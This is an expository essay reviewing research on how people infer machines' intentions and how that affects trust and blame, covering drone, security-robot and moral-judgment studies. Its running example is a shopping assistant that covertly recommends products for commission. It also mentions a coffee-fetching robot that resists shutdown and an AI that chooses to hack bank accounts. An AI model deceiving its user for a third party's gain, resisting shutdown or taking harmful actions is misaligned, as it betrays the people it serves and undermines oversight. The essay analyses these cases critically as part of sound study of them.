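### What depends on the dispute

The dispute affects how companies should present their products. Stamatiou and Karakonstantis describe an American couple who sued Google after Google Maps directed them through a dangerous neighbourhood, where attackers robbed and seriously injured them. Navigation apps don't claim to protect drivers from criminals, but Stamatiou and Karakonstantis think users come to expect more than reliable directions. Voice assistants raise such expectations by handling many tasks, talking like a companion and expressing no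 doubt about what they say. If the sceptics are right, a company that encourages users to treat its assistant as a trusted friend is leading them to make a mistake, even when the assistant works well.

The dispute also affects whom a user can resent. On Ryan's view, the owner of the mediocre vacuum cleaner can feel betrayed by the company but only disappointed in the assistant. Manzini and colleagues, like Ryan, want to hold companies to account, so the dispute matters less for legal responsibility than it may seem.

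The distinction between trust and reliance matters least when someone is deciding whether to let a machine manage the household budget. Dorsch and Deroy want to give up on trustworthy AI and instead tell people how reliable a system is, for example with an accuracy score. They have in mind tools such as one used in child welfare to predict whether a family will become involved with the authorities in the long run. Researchers can compare those predictions with what happened later, but a shopper can seldom check her purchases this way.

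Dorsch and Deroy also define reliability strictly. A reliable system succeeds in the situations it encounters and would succeed in relevant ones that haven't occurred. A doubled commission is surely one of these, so by their definition the commission-driven assistant was never reliable at serving its user, even though it would have scored perfectly on its first year. A shopper who agrees with them that machines warrant reliance but not trust still needs to find out what her assistant would do for a higher commission.

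## What people infer about a robot's intentions and how it affects their trust

Most shoppers have to guess their assistant's goals from its choices, its manner, or what its maker tells them. Researchers have studied such guesses mainly with robots, by asking people what they think a robot is trying to do and whether they would let it act alone.

### Questionnaires about moral trust

A robot can be good at its job and still seem dishonest, so a single score for trust can hide what people think of it. The psychologists Daniel Ullman and Bertram Malle designed the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust to separate performance trust, the belief that a robot can do its job, from moral trust, the belief that it is honest and decent. Each kind has its own subscales of four words or phrases each, such as "predictable" or "principled", and people rate how well each one describes the robot, from 0 to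 7.

People rating a robot can also answer that a word, such as "sincere", does not fit. Without that option, someone who thinks no machine can be sincere would have to give the robot a zero, the same score she would give a robot she considered a liar. The option lets people express the sceptical view that machines are neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy.

| | Subscales in the first version | Subscales after revision |
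|---|---|---|
| Performance trust | Reliable, capable | Reliable, competent |
| Moral trust | Sincere, ethical | Transparent, ethical, benevolent |

The benevolence subscale includes words such as "kind" and "considerate". The first version of the measure had no such subscale, so a shopping assistant could get the top score for moral trust by seeming candid and principled, even if nobody thought it wished its user well.

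*Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (2023) used the measure in a laboratory at the University of Southern Denmark, where people met a small humanoid robot. After the robot deliberately violated their trust, moral trust fell significantly (p = 0.003) but performance trust did not change significantly (p = 0.07). The two results don't establish that moral trust fell further than performance trust, though they might mean that people treat a let-down as a flaw of character more than of skill. Technical problems with the robot forced the researchers to discard ten of their 24 participants, and with 14 left, the study could easily have missed a real change in performance trust. A hidden human operator also controlled the robot, so any goodwill or ill will that people detected could only have been the operator's.

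Other researchers build their questionnaires on ability, benevolence and integrity, the three parts of trustworthiness in Mayer and colleagues' model. In a 2026 study of an assistant built into Reddit, Mao and colleagues measured benevolence with three statements, including "This AI assistant has my best interests in mind". The 270 participants gave the assistant an average of 5.40 out of 7 for ability, 4.81 for integrity and 4.14 for benevolence.

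The midpoint of the scale is 4, so on average people neither agreed nor disagreed that the assistant was on their side. This was sensible, because they had seen it comment on only one post about COVID-19 vaccines. The assistant was also not choosing what to say, because the researchers had prepared its comments in advance with another AI model and everyone in the same group saw the same text.

Mao and colleagues randomly varied whether the assistant performed one function or three, and whether it gave a short reason for its output. Performing three functions made it seem more versatile but had no reliable effect on benevolence or the other ratings. Giving a reason seemed to raise benevolence ratings slightly (p = 0.021), but the effect was no longer significant after they corrected for testing 12 effects.

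Differences between the participants were more closely related to their ratings of benevolence. For example, people who found the assistant more intelligent also tended to think it more benevolent. This is odd, because a more intelligent assistant isn't more likely to act for its user's benefit. Perhaps a good impression of one quality improves people's impressions of the others. Perceived intelligence was most strongly related to ability (0.65), less to integrity (0.49) and least to benevolence (0.36), as expected if people partly separate the three.

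People who believe a robot is benevolent also seem to trust it more. *The Effect of Trust and its Antecedents on Robot Acceptance* (2023) reports on 239 people's first impressions of a social robot. Those who found it warm or competent tended to trust it more, and their ratings of its ability and benevolence statistically accounted for this link. Ratings of integrity did not, although a further analysis suggested that integrity may matter indirectly, by making a robot seem more able and benevolent. These findings are correlational, so people may also have rated the robot as benevolent because they already trusted it.

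### Cautious and bold drones

These questionnaires record what people believe about a robot's intentions but do not show whether they are right. Xie, Bodala and colleagues (2019) could check this in *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks* because they defined the robot's aims themselves, as an equation.

Four hundred people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, played an online game with a simulated drone. In the first task, the drone searched for targets by taking photographs. It had to choose between two locations with different weather and numbers of targets. Each participant said which location they would choose, predicted what the drone would do, and then either let it decide or gave up some points to take control. Participants earned points if the mission succeeded, and the highest scorers had a chance to win an extra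 $10.

Xie and colleagues used four types of drone, combining two levels of capability with two attitudes to risk. A highly capable drone succeeded every time in clear weather, 83% of the time in rain and 66% of the time in a thunderstorm. A less capable one succeeded 66% of the time in clear weather and never in rain or a thunderstorm.

The attitude to risk came from a formula that economists use for people:

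U(o) = (1 − e^(−ao)) / a

Here o is the outcome, such as the number of targets found, U(o) is the value the drone assigns to it, and a sets the drone's attitude to risk. If a is positive, each extra target adds less value than the one before, which favors safer choices. If a is negative, each extra target adds more value than the one before. For each location, the drone multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results, then goes to the location with the higher total. Xie and colleagues set a to 0.8 for the cautious drones and −0.2 for the bold ones.

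Suppose that a highly capable drone can photograph two targets in clear weather or four in a thunderstorm, and that failure is worth nothing.

| Drone | Value of two targets for certain | Value of a 66% chance of four | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious (a = 0.8) | 1.00 | 0.66 × 1.20 = 0.79 | Two targets |
| Bold (a = −0.2) | 2.46 | 0.66 × 6.13 = 4.04 | Four targets |

The values are meaningful only when compared within a row. A drone switches from two targets to four when the chance of success reaches U(2)/U(4), which simplifies to 1/(1 + e^(−2a)). This threshold is about 83% for the cautious drone and 40% for the bold one. A drone that maximised the average number of targets would switch at 50%.

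The two drones therefore choose differently only when the chance of finding four targets is between 40% and 83%. Someone who watched them only in good weather couldn't tell them apart, just as nobody could tell the two shopping assistants apart before the commission doubled. Xie and colleagues gave each participant five rounds of searching, with varied weather and numbers of targets, and showed them the result of each mission.

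### Reading aims from choices

The participants' inferences were fairly accurate. On a scale from 0 to 1, they rated the more capable drones' capability at 0.52 on average and the less capable drones' at 0.29. They rated the bold drones' appetite for risk at 0.66 and the cautious drones' at 0.42. Xie and colleagues had told half the participants, 200 people, that they were playing with a robot. At the end, these participants chose which of four descriptions fit their drone. Depending on the type of drone, between 53% and 70% chose correctly, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

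The other 200 people believed that another human player was choosing the locations, although the same software chose them. In this group, 53% of those who had a cautious drone of low capability described it as cautious and highly capable. Xie and colleagues suggest that its safe choices led to more successes. This is a problem for anyone who judges ability from results, because if a drone avoids storms, its results won't show that it can't cope with them.

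People also applied what they had learned about the drone selectively. The mapping task needed the same skill as the search task, taking photographs in bad weather, but involved a choice between a wide map and an accurate one. The firefighting task needed a new skill but involved the same choice between risk and safety as the search. Ratings of capability changed less from searching to mapping (0.14) than from searching to firefighting (0.17), while ratings of intention changed more from searching to mapping (0.22) than from searching to firefighting (0.16). The differences are small, but they suggest that people kept separate beliefs about the drone's capability and its intentions.

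People's beliefs about the robot's capability and its intention were both related to how much they said they trusted it. In a statistical model of the 200 people who had been told it was a robot, capability had a weight of 0.42 and intention 0.18. A drone rated 10 points more capable on a 100-point scale would get about 4 points more trust, and one rated 10 points bolder would get about 2 points more.

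### A drone that takes the same risks

The results looked different when Xie and colleagues analysed whether people let the drone decide. Their model can be written as

log-odds of letting it decide = 1.36 + 0.94C − 1.80I − 2.35P + 3.99(I × P) + 2.46R

C is the drone's rated capability and I is its rated intention, which in the searching and firefighting tasks means its willingness to take risks. P is 1 if the participant would have chosen the riskier option herself and 0 if she would have chosen the safer one. R is the part of her stated trust left unexplained by C and I.

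A bolder drone was less attractive to people who preferred the safe option, for whom the terms containing P are zero and the effect of boldness was −1.80. It was more attractive to people who preferred the risky option, for whom the effect was −1.80 + 3.99 = 2.19. The table shows the model's estimates of how often people would let a drone decide if they rated its capability at 0.5 and R was zero.

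| Participant's own choice | Drone seems cautious (0.42) | Drone seems bold (0.66) |
|---|---|---|
| Safer option | 75% | 66% |
| Riskier option | 60% | 72% |

People delegated more readily to a drone whose intentions seemed to match their own. Xie and colleagues compared models of delegation by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards a good fit to the data and penalises extra terms. A model that used only people's stated trust in the drone scored 82 points worse than the full model (lower scores are better). Dropping intention from the full model worsened the score by 84 points, compared with 39 for dropping capability.

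That comparison somewhat exaggerates the importance of intention. Xie and colleagues also report a second criterion with a different penalty per term, and the gap between the two scores implies that removing intention took three terms out of the model, while removing capability took out two. The three probably included P, the participant's own preference, which does not describe the drone. The match between the drone's apparent aims and the participant's still has a large effect, since the interaction between I and P is one of the most statistically secure results in the model.

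Xie and colleagues also found that stated trust did not match behaviour when they compared robots with supposed humans. People who thought they were playing with a person reported more trust and believed that the other player's aims were closer to their own, but they were not significantly more likely to let the other player decide. When points were at stake, people seem to have relied more on the choices they had watched.

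"Intention" in this experiment means an attitude to risk, and none of the drones was for or against the participant. A similar choice for a shopping assistant would be whether to buy a refurbished vacuum cleaner with a short guarantee or pay more for a new one. An assistant could match its user's taste for bargains and still pick the bargain that pays the highest commission. The experiment gives good evidence that people can infer a system's aim from its choices and use what they infer, but it didn't test whether they can tell if a system is acting for their benefit.

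### Security robots with stated aims

Joseph Lyons of the US Air Force Research Laboratory and his colleagues came closer to testing goodwill by describing a robot's intentions to people. In *Trusting Autonomous Security Robots* (2021), 320 people watched a video of a robot guarding an entrance. It checked visitors' credentials and sent anyone it couldn't verify back to a security checkpoint. It also used a non-lethal weapon on one of the three visitors, who was working for the researchers.

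*Trusting Robocop* (Gallimore, Lyons and colleagues, 2019), an earlier study of 200 people by the same team, used a similar video and describes the scene in more detail. The third visitor looks confused when the robot turns him away, and steps forward to scan his badge again. The robot warns him, then fires a bright strobe light at him, and he covers his eyes and retreats. The researchers deliberately left it unclear whether the man or the robot was at fault.

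Gallimore and colleagues measured trust as willingness to rely on the robot, with statements such as "I would rely on the robot without hesitation". They measured perceived trustworthiness separately. The statements about benevolence included "The robot is very concerned about others' welfare", and those about integrity included "I like the robot's values". Women rated the robot higher than men did on both trust and trustworthiness, although everyone had watched the same two minutes of video.

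The 2021 experiment varied the robot's reliability and which of four social intents it was described as having, making eight combinations. Reliability affected both trust and perceived trustworthiness. Stated intent affected perceived trustworthiness, but the summary of results reports no effect on trust. People who learned that the robot would sacrifice itself rated its benevolence and integrity higher than people who read about its other intents (Lyons, Sycara and colleagues, 2021, in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*).

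People may therefore have thought better of a self-sacrificing robot without becoming more willing to depend on it, possibly because the video gave them more direct evidence about its reliability. Reliability matters because even a self-sacrificing guard is dangerous if it points its weapon at the wrong person.

Stated intent did affect trust in a later experiment. Lyons, Jessup and Vo (2024), in *The Role of Decision Authority and Stated Social Intent*, recruited 340 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and varied both a security robot's stated intent and its authority to make decisions. People trusted the robot more when it was described as having benevolent intentions than self-protective ones. For several measures, the effect of intent also depended on the robot's authority, and intent seemed to matter most when the robot could decide how to act on it.

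A security robot that puts its own safety first is alarming to meet at a gate, so the self-protective description may have lowered trust. The difference between the two descriptions therefore doesn't establish that benevolence raised it. Both experiments also asked people about a robot they would never meet. Participants in both favoured using it on military sites over public places, which suggests that they had reservations about meeting one themselves.

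These results are also hard to apply to a machine that works for a particular person. A robot guard can be benevolent towards visitors, the people inside the building or its owner, and these groups may need different things from it. Gallimore and colleagues asked about "others' welfare", which is broader than loyalty. People might rate a shopping assistant highly on that statement because it serves the sellers' interests.

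### "I can't quite reach the buttons"

In some studies, telling people a robot's intentions made little difference. In *Robot-stated limitations but not intentions promote user assistance* (2016), Cameron, Loh and colleagues tested what a guide robot should say when it needs help. The robot, ROBO-GUIDE, led visitors through a university building but couldn't operate the lift. They showed 364 people a 90-second video of the robot leading someone to a laboratory and asking that person to press the lift buttons.

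The video had four versions. In one, the robot gave the purpose of each request ("Please press the down button to call the lift"). In another, it mentioned what it couldn't do ("I can't quite reach the buttons"). In the third it did both, and in the fourth it did neither.

Viewers who heard about the robot's limitations were somewhat more willing to use it (4.57 against 4.26 on a seven-point scale). They also liked it more and found its requests clearer. Hearing the robot state its intentions made viewers like it slightly more but had no significant effect on their willingness to use it. When the robot stated only its intentions, viewers found its requests less clear than when it stated neither its intentions nor its limitations.

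Neither kind of statement affected people's trust in the robot's character or its competence. Cameron and colleagues measured trust by asking people how well 16 words described the robot, including "loyal", "honest" and "deceptive" as well as "capable" and "reliable". The answers separated into beliefs about character and beliefs about competence, much as the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust would predict. The researchers suggest that the robot's nearly faultless performance may have left little room for trust to rise.

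Viewers in the study watched somebody else press a robot's buttons, then reported whether they would use one themselves. Despite its title, the study didn't measure whether anyone helped a robot. The two kinds of statement also differed in tone as well as content. The version with limitations included friendly remarks such as "good thing you're here to do that for me", and the researchers found that liking explained much of its effect. It also included "I am here as your tour guide", which sounds like a statement of intention.

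The intentions that didn't affect trust were also modest. When a robot explains that a button calls the lift, people learn what it is about to do, but not whose interests it will put first if something goes wrong. The result therefore doesn't contradict the security-robot experiments, in which the stated intentions were about how the robot would treat people. It does suggest that announcing its goals isn't enough to make a robot seem more trustworthy. In Atkinson's small survey, ratings of a machine's goodwill had no significant correlation with people's choices, which is some further reason for caution.

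### Agency and betrayal

In their review of teams of people and machines, Lyons and colleagues propose that goodwill becomes important when a machine seems able to act on its own. This could explain why stated goodwill might matter for a security robot with discretion but not for a robot in a lift. They compare an autopilot with an autonomous fighter aircraft that flies alongside a pilot. The pilot trusts both with his life. He can easily verify what the autopilot does, but he has to believe that the autonomous fighter will support him in situations nobody has planned for. Without that belief, he would keep checking on it when he should be flying.

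The review cites Lee and See's view that any benevolence people see in automation belongs to its designer. Lyons and colleagues expect this to change as machines become more autonomous, because people may begin to credit the machines themselves with intentions. *Perception of experience influences altruism and perception of agency influences trust* reports that people's trust in a machine depended on how much agency they saw in it, while their altruism towards it depended on how capable they thought it was of having experiences.

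A robot's stated intention helps predict what it will do only if the robot has the discretion to act on that intention. Lyons, Hobbs and colleagues (2023), in *Responsible (use of) AI*, imagine a rescue robot that finds a victim, announces that it wants to help, and then drives past because it has no authority to leave its programmed route. The victim would have been wrong to take comfort from the announcement, even if it was sincere. On this view, the robot with more authority in the 2024 experiment benefited more from a benevolent description because people could better predict its actions from that description.

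That experiment also provides some of the evidence missing from Atkinson's unfinished warehouse trials. The 2024 results fit his expectation that people see less benevolence in help a machine must give, although the participants were judging a guard and did not need rescuing themselves.

If a machine's apparent agency makes its goodwill more valuable, it should also make a let-down worse. When a supermarket till charges a customer twice for detergent, she assumes the till is faulty. But when an automated assistant compares forty vacuum cleaners and recommends a mediocre one for the commission, it seems to have chosen against her interests. The more she believed it could choose, the harder it is for her to put the recommendation down to a fault. She may feel betrayed even if, as some philosophers think, machines can't betray anyone.

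Some indirect evidence supports this half of the proposal. Lyons and colleagues describe an experiment by Schelble and colleagues in which an AI system had instructions to avoid collateral damage but carried out an air strike that caused a lot of it. Neither an apology nor a denial restored people's trust. In another experiment, trust fell when a robot departed from a human operator's plan. Explaining what the robot had observed limited the loss of trust, and people who heard this explanation did not think the robot was any less able.

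The experiments differed in how much harm the machine did and in what it said afterwards, so they don't show that people forgive a machine's mistakes but not its bad intentions. An explanation might also have helped after the air strike, and an apology might have failed after the change of plan. Neither comparison varied how much agency the machine seemed to have. A proper test would have the same machine let people down in the same way and change only whether they believed it could have acted otherwise.

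### The same robot with a better description

In the security-robot experiments, describing the robot as more benevolent was enough to improve people's opinion of it, without any change to the robot itself. The maker of the commission-driven shopping assistant could add "I always put your interests first" to its opening message. The assistant would still buy the mediocre vacuum cleaner when the commission doubled, but if users responded as the participants did, they would rate it as more benevolent, and some might trust it with more money.

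Lyons and colleagues warn that if a machine claims to share a person's goals but isn't working towards them, the person may conclude that it is trying to exploit her. This gives a maker some reason to be honest, but only if users are likely to discover that a claim is false. An advertised promise at least commits the company, but the participants in these experiments were responding only to a few sentences about a robot's intentions.

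If two makers would have their assistants print the same opening message, an inspector can't use that message to tell which assistant she has. Participants in Xie and colleagues' study had better evidence, because they watched drones choose where to go in conditions where a cautious drone and a bold one would go to different places.

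## Whether people judge machines by intentions or by outcomes

The people who watched Xie and colleagues' drones had to decide whether to rely on a machine before they knew how its next mission would turn out. People also judge machines after someone has been hurt or cheated. The largest set of experiments on these later judgments seems to contradict the evidence that a machine's intentions matter to people. In *How Humans Judge Machines*, Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues (2021) conclude that people "judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes".

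### The same act by a person and by a machine

The book draws on more than 80 randomised experiments with 5,904 Americans. Each participant read seven or eight short stories. Each story had two versions, which differed only in whether a person or a machine acted, so any differences in the ratings came from that change. About 150 to 200 people judged each version.

In one story, a tsunami is approaching a town of 10,000 people. A politician or an algorithm can either save half the town for certain or try to evacuate everyone, with a 50% chance of success. Both options save 5,000 people on average. The politician or algorithm tries to save everyone and fails, and many people die. Participants liked the politician more and thought the politician's decision was more morally right, although both made the same choice with the same result. They rated the two decisions as equally intentional.

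The result was similar for road accidents. When a delivery vehicle swerved to avoid a falling tree and seriously injured a pedestrian, participants judged a driverless car more harshly than a human driver. They even saw the car's action as slightly more intentional, perhaps because they attributed the driver's accident to bad luck and the car's to a defect.

But participants sometimes judged people more harshly than machines. They thought a manager who never selected Hispanic applicants for interview had acted more intentionally, and more wrongly, than an algorithm that did the same.

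### Harm multiplied by intention

Participants rated how harmful and how intentional each act was, which the researchers converted to scales from 0 (not at all) to 1 (extremely). The scale for wrongness ran from 0 (extremely right) through 0.5 (neither) to 1 (extremely wrong). To find a pattern across the stories, Hidalgo and colleagues fitted an equation to more than 27,000 responses, once for machines and once for people. Leaving out the constant and the error term, it is

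W = B₁H + B₂I + B₃HI

W is wrongness, H is harm and I is intention. The product HI is large only when an act is both harmful and intentional.

| | Machine's act | Person's act |
|---|---|---|
| Harm (B₁) | 0.345 | 0.182 |
| Intention (B₂) | −0.168 | −0.163 |
| Harm × intention (B₃) | 0.303 | 0.513 |

Harm by itself affects people's judgments nearly twice as much when a machine acts as when a person does, but harm combined with intention affects them much more when a person acts. Intention by itself has a negative sign, probably because some stories were about good deeds, and people give more credit for doing good on purpose.

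This example is exaggerated and uses invented numbers to make the consequences easier to see. Suppose people rated the wrongness of a machine's act as 0.6 × H and that of a person's act as H × I, where H is harm and I is intention. Either an automated shopping assistant or a human personal shopper chooses a vacuum cleaner for a woman, and it gives her a severe electric shock, with a harm of 0.8.

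| Why the buyer chose it (invented numbers) | Shopping assistant (0.6 × H) | Personal shopper (H × I) |
|---|---|---|
| Relied on an outdated safety list (intention 0.1) | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| Knew about the fault but wanted the commission (intention 0.9) | 0.48 | 0.72 |

The assistant looks worse than the shopper after the accident and better after the deliberate wrong.

People consider intention when they judge machines, but they give it less weight than when they judge people. According to the fitted equation, when harm is 0.8, going from no intention to full intention adds 0.07 to the wrongness of a machine's act and 0.25 to that of a person's, so intention counts less than a third as much for machines. Hidalgo's own summary in Scientific American, *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines*, overstates the finding when it calls intent irrelevant to how people judge machines.

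His slogan also understates how much outcomes matter when people judge each other. Ratings of harm alone explained more than 40% of the variation in judgments of wrongness, for machines and people alike. Adding ratings of intention and the product of harm and intention raised this to only 43% for machines and 48% for people.

Ratings of harm also reflect more than outcomes. Participants rated the algorithm's failed evacuation as more harmful than the politician's, although the story described the same disaster. Some may have called an act harmful because they already disapproved of it, which would inflate the apparent effect of harm. Hidalgo and colleagues admit that the equation rests on a "heroic assumption", since all three ratings depend on whether a person or a machine acted.

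Hidalgo and colleagues also tried to repeat a study by Malle and colleagues, which asked people about a runaway mine train that would kill four miners unless someone diverted it towards one. In the original study, participants blamed a repairman for diverting the train but blamed a robot for failing to divert it. This reversal did not clearly reappear among the roughly 350 people in the repeat study, who blamed the man more than the robot (45 against 37 out of 100).

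### A machine that seems able to plan

If people judge machines differently from humans because machines seem to have different minds, then changing how a machine's mind seems should change the judgment. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo, 2022) tested this with 625 British participants. Each read about Alice, who was a human for 118 participants and a machine for the other 507. The machine came in four versions, which combined high or low agency (the ability to plan and act) with high or low experience (the ability to feel). Participants then judged Alice's conduct in nine stories, including the tsunami and the falling tree.

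The earlier pattern returned, though with smaller differences. Describing the machine as high in agency moved judgments closer to those of the human Alice, while describing it as able to feel had no reliable effect. The researchers summarised the judgments in three equations:

- Human: W = 0.161 + 0.204H + 0.372I + 0.226HI
- High-agency machine: W = 0.198 + 0.215H + 0.222I + 0.310HI
- Low-agency machine: W = 0.198 + 0.380H + 0.222I

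The table applies these equations to the invented ratings for the faulty vacuum cleaner.

| | Human | High-agency machine | Low-agency machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident (H = 0.8, I = 0.1) | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Deliberate wrong (H = 0.8, I = 0.9) | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.70 |

Averaged over every combination of harm and intention, the gap between machine and human was 0.030 for high-agency machines and 0.068 for low-agency ones.

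The equations include only terms that were statistically significant in both of the team's analyses. They therefore omit an effect from the analysis that allowed for some participants being harsher judges than others, in which high agency also reduced the weight of intention by 0.317. With that term included, agency makes intention count for more only when harm is above about 0.79, and the median harm rating was 0.4. The evidence that agency makes harm count for less is stronger, since this held in both analyses at the levels of intention that participants usually reported.

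Zhang and colleagues point out that a marketing team could exploit their result. After an accident, people might judge a manufacturer more leniently if it described its machine as a capable agent that did its best.

### Blaming an AI agent

Newer experiments use stories about AI agents and chatbots. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) gave about 160 people in Britain and the United States a story about an AI system that makes money by hacking bank accounts. Account holders lose money in every version, but the versions differ in who chose the goal and who chose the hacking. Participants rated blame from 0 to 100.

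| Version of the story | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
|---|---|---|
| The user tells the AI to make money by hacking | 47 | 87 |
| The user asks for money and the AI chooses hacking | 74 | 50 |
| The AI decides to seek money for its own influence, and chooses hacking | 73 | 49 |

Participants blamed the AI much more when it had chosen the harmful method itself. If they had judged it only by outcomes, they would have blamed it about the same each time. But they blamed it no more for stealing to gain influence than for stealing to carry out an innocent request. They seem to have cared whether the AI chose to do harm and hardly at all what the money was for, though with about 50 people per version, the experiment could have missed a small difference.

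In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so the AI gave the instructions and the human did the hacking. Participants consistently saw the human as more of a cause than an AI that did the same thing. This fits the earlier finding that people judge each other more harshly for deliberate wrongs.

Blaming a machine can also affect who pays for the damage. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases where generative AI had caused unintended harm, for example through a weight-loss plan. About 36% assigned some of the fault to the AI system. The researchers then told the jurors that the law can't hold a program at fault, and asked them to divide the fault among the victim, the user and the company that deployed the system. Part of the AI's share went to the victim or the user in 27% to 73% of the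 cases in which jurors had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers counted.

In some of Hidalgo and colleagues' stories, participants instead assigned more responsibility to the company. When an advertisement caused outrage, for example, they held the company more responsible if an AI system had designed it than if a human marketer had. That story has no careless user or victim to share the blame, which may explain the difference. If the vacuum cleaner's owner sued, a jury might ask why she hadn't checked the assistant's choice.

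### Inferring good character from intelligence

Before anything has gone wrong, people may know little about a system except that it is clever. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026) reports nine preregistered studies with 3,895 people, mainly British, on whether people take intelligence as a sign of morality.

In one study, 362 people read about a breakthrough that raised the intelligence of either a man called Tom or a system called OmegaAI from very low to superhuman. The researchers defined intelligence narrowly, as the ability to achieve whatever goal one is working towards. They asked separately about moral competence, such as knowing what people consider wrong, and moral motivation, such as wanting to help others and avoid harm.

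Participants expected both moral knowledge and moral motivation to rise. It makes sense that a cleverer system would know more about morality, but nothing in the story suggested that it would care more. The expected rise in moral motivation was larger for OmegaAI (1.07 standard deviations of the change in ratings) than for Tom (0.56). Trust in OmegaAI also rose, by 1.05 on the same measure, while trust in Tom hardly changed.

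In another study, 365 people said directly how they expected the breakthrough to change Tom or OmegaAI. Those who expected a larger increase in moral motivation also expected a larger increase in trustworthiness. On average, participants also expected OmegaAI to become more dangerous.

Inferring goodwill from competence is risky because a system can be good at achieving its goals whatever those goals are. Philosophers call the general claim the orthogonality thesis: almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. A more intelligent version of the commission-driven assistant would be better at finding products with high commissions and recommending them convincingly. A user who took its fluent comparisons as evidence of goodwill would trust it more as it became more able to exploit her.

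Some philosophers reject the thesis, holding that a sufficiently rational agent would discover what is right and be moved by it. There is also growing evidence that today's more capable AI systems agree better with people's moral intuitions. Myers and Everett attribute this largely to deliberate safety training. If they are right, people who infer good character from intelligence will often be correct, but for a bad reason, and they will misjudge a capable system whose developer did too little of that training.

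One weakness of these studies is that their questions about motivation included how fair and unbiased the system would be. Someone could expect a clever program to be impartial, as a calculator is, without believing that it cares about anyone. The studies also asked for opinions about imaginary systems, so they don't show how much people would delegate to a clever assistant they had used.

### Before and after the act

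A user deciding whether to delegate to a machine has to predict what it will do, and knowing its aims helps, but someone assigning blame already knows what happened. Perceived intentions can therefore affect delegation, as they did with the drones, even if people give them little weight when judging a machine's mistakes.

Other evidence suggests that people look beyond results when they decide whom to trust. *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, by Myers and Everett, reports four studies with 2,604 people. Participants distrusted utilitarian AI advisers, meaning ones that favoured whatever produced the best overall result. People may want good outcomes from a machine and still hesitate to take moral advice from one that considers only outcomes.

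The experiments also used "intention" to mean different things. With the drones, it meant an attitude to risk, which helps predict the next choice. Hidalgo and colleagues asked whether an act was intentional, meaning deliberate. A shopping assistant buys every vacuum cleaner deliberately, whether it is serving its user or its maker. The results therefore don't show how much people would care, before or after a bad purchase, whom the assistant was trying to benefit.

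The difference in timing is a plausible explanation, but it has not been tested directly, because none of these experiments asked the same people to decide whether to depend on a machine and later whether to blame it. The two judgments also influence each other. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) found that when one AI did something immoral, people thought worse of AIs in general, and that this spread further than when a human was at fault. Blaming one assistant could therefore make people less willing to try another that had done nothing wrong.

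### How people should judge machines

Hidalgo and colleagues stress that they studied how people do judge machines, which doesn't settle how people should. They give the example of a diagnostic tool that makes fewer mistakes than doctors. If people rejected it because they found its mistakes harder to forgive, patients could lose out. The same applies to driverless cars. A pedestrian's injuries are no worse because software was steering, and a city that banned the cars after an accident people would have forgiven in a human driver might end up with more injuries.

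A better argument for reacting strongly to a machine's accident is that every car running the same software may share the fault, whereas one driver's clumsy swerve is little evidence of how other people drive. Waymo's November recalls, for example, covered its whole fleet. A strong reaction makes sense as a demand to find and fix the fault, even if the car did nothing morally worse than a driver would have.

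Going easier on machines for deliberate wrongs is harder to defend. Someone working out compensation for the electric shock from the vacuum cleaner may not need to know why the assistant chose it, since the injury is the same either way. But the owner also has to decide whether to keep the assistant. A new safety list will fix the problem if the assistant relied on an outdated one, but not if it chose the vacuum cleaner to earn a commission, because it will still buy dangerous products when the commission is high enough.

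## A definition of intention that can be tested on machines

The owner of the dangerous vacuum cleaner needs to know what her assistant was trying to achieve before she decides whether to keep it. Computer scientists often avoid claiming that a program tries to achieve anything. Some researchers on manipulation, for instance, wrote only that a system "acts as if it were pursuing an incentive". In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) object that this phrase is unclear and offer a definition of intention that an observer can test.

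Under their definition, an agent intended to cause an outcome if another action would be just as good for the agent were it guaranteed to cause that outcome too. In their example, Alice waters her plants and they grow. If the plants were sure to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them, so she waters them intending to make them grow.

Suppose the user's sister is about to give her a good vacuum cleaner. If the assistant was shopping so that the user would have one, it no longer has any reason to buy one, but if it was shopping for the commission, it has as much reason as before.

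### Side-effects, mixed reasons and luck

Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. If the insurer were going to pay him anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intended to collect the money. If the car were going to burn anyway, he would still start the fire, so he did not intend to destroy the car.

A robot surgeon operates on a patient who has a small chance of surviving the operation and no chance without it. The patient dies. The robot did not intend the death, because certain death without surgery doesn't make withholding surgery as good as operating. If the patient had survived, the robot would have intended the survival, because it would have had no reason to operate if the patient were going to survive anyway.

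An agent can also intend something only as a means. A robot that fetches coffee has to find beans, work the espresso machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off before it finishes. If somebody had already bought the beans, it could skip finding them. The same is true of the other steps, so the robot intends all three, including resisting shutdown, although its owner asked only for coffee.

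Intention also depends on what the agent believes. In an example from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He gets so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead, but he did not intend to kill him in this way.

The simple definition fails when someone has several reasons for acting. Alice gives to charity because she wants to help people, look good to her friends and get a tax deduction. Suppose each benefit is worth $40 to her and the donation costs $50, so no single benefit would be worth the money. Donating leaves her $70 better off. If she were sure to get one of these benefits without donating, she would still donate, because keeping her money would leave her only $40 better off. The simple definition therefore implies that she intended none of the three.

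But if she were sure of two benefits, keeping her money would be worth $80, and she would stop donating. Ward and colleagues therefore let an observer guarantee several outcomes together. An outcome counts as intended if it belongs to a set of outcomes that, when guaranteed, removes the agent's reason to act, and if every outcome in the set is needed to do so. Each of Alice's three benefits belongs to such a set. The newsletter the charity sends her isn't intended, because guaranteeing it makes no difference to whether she donates.

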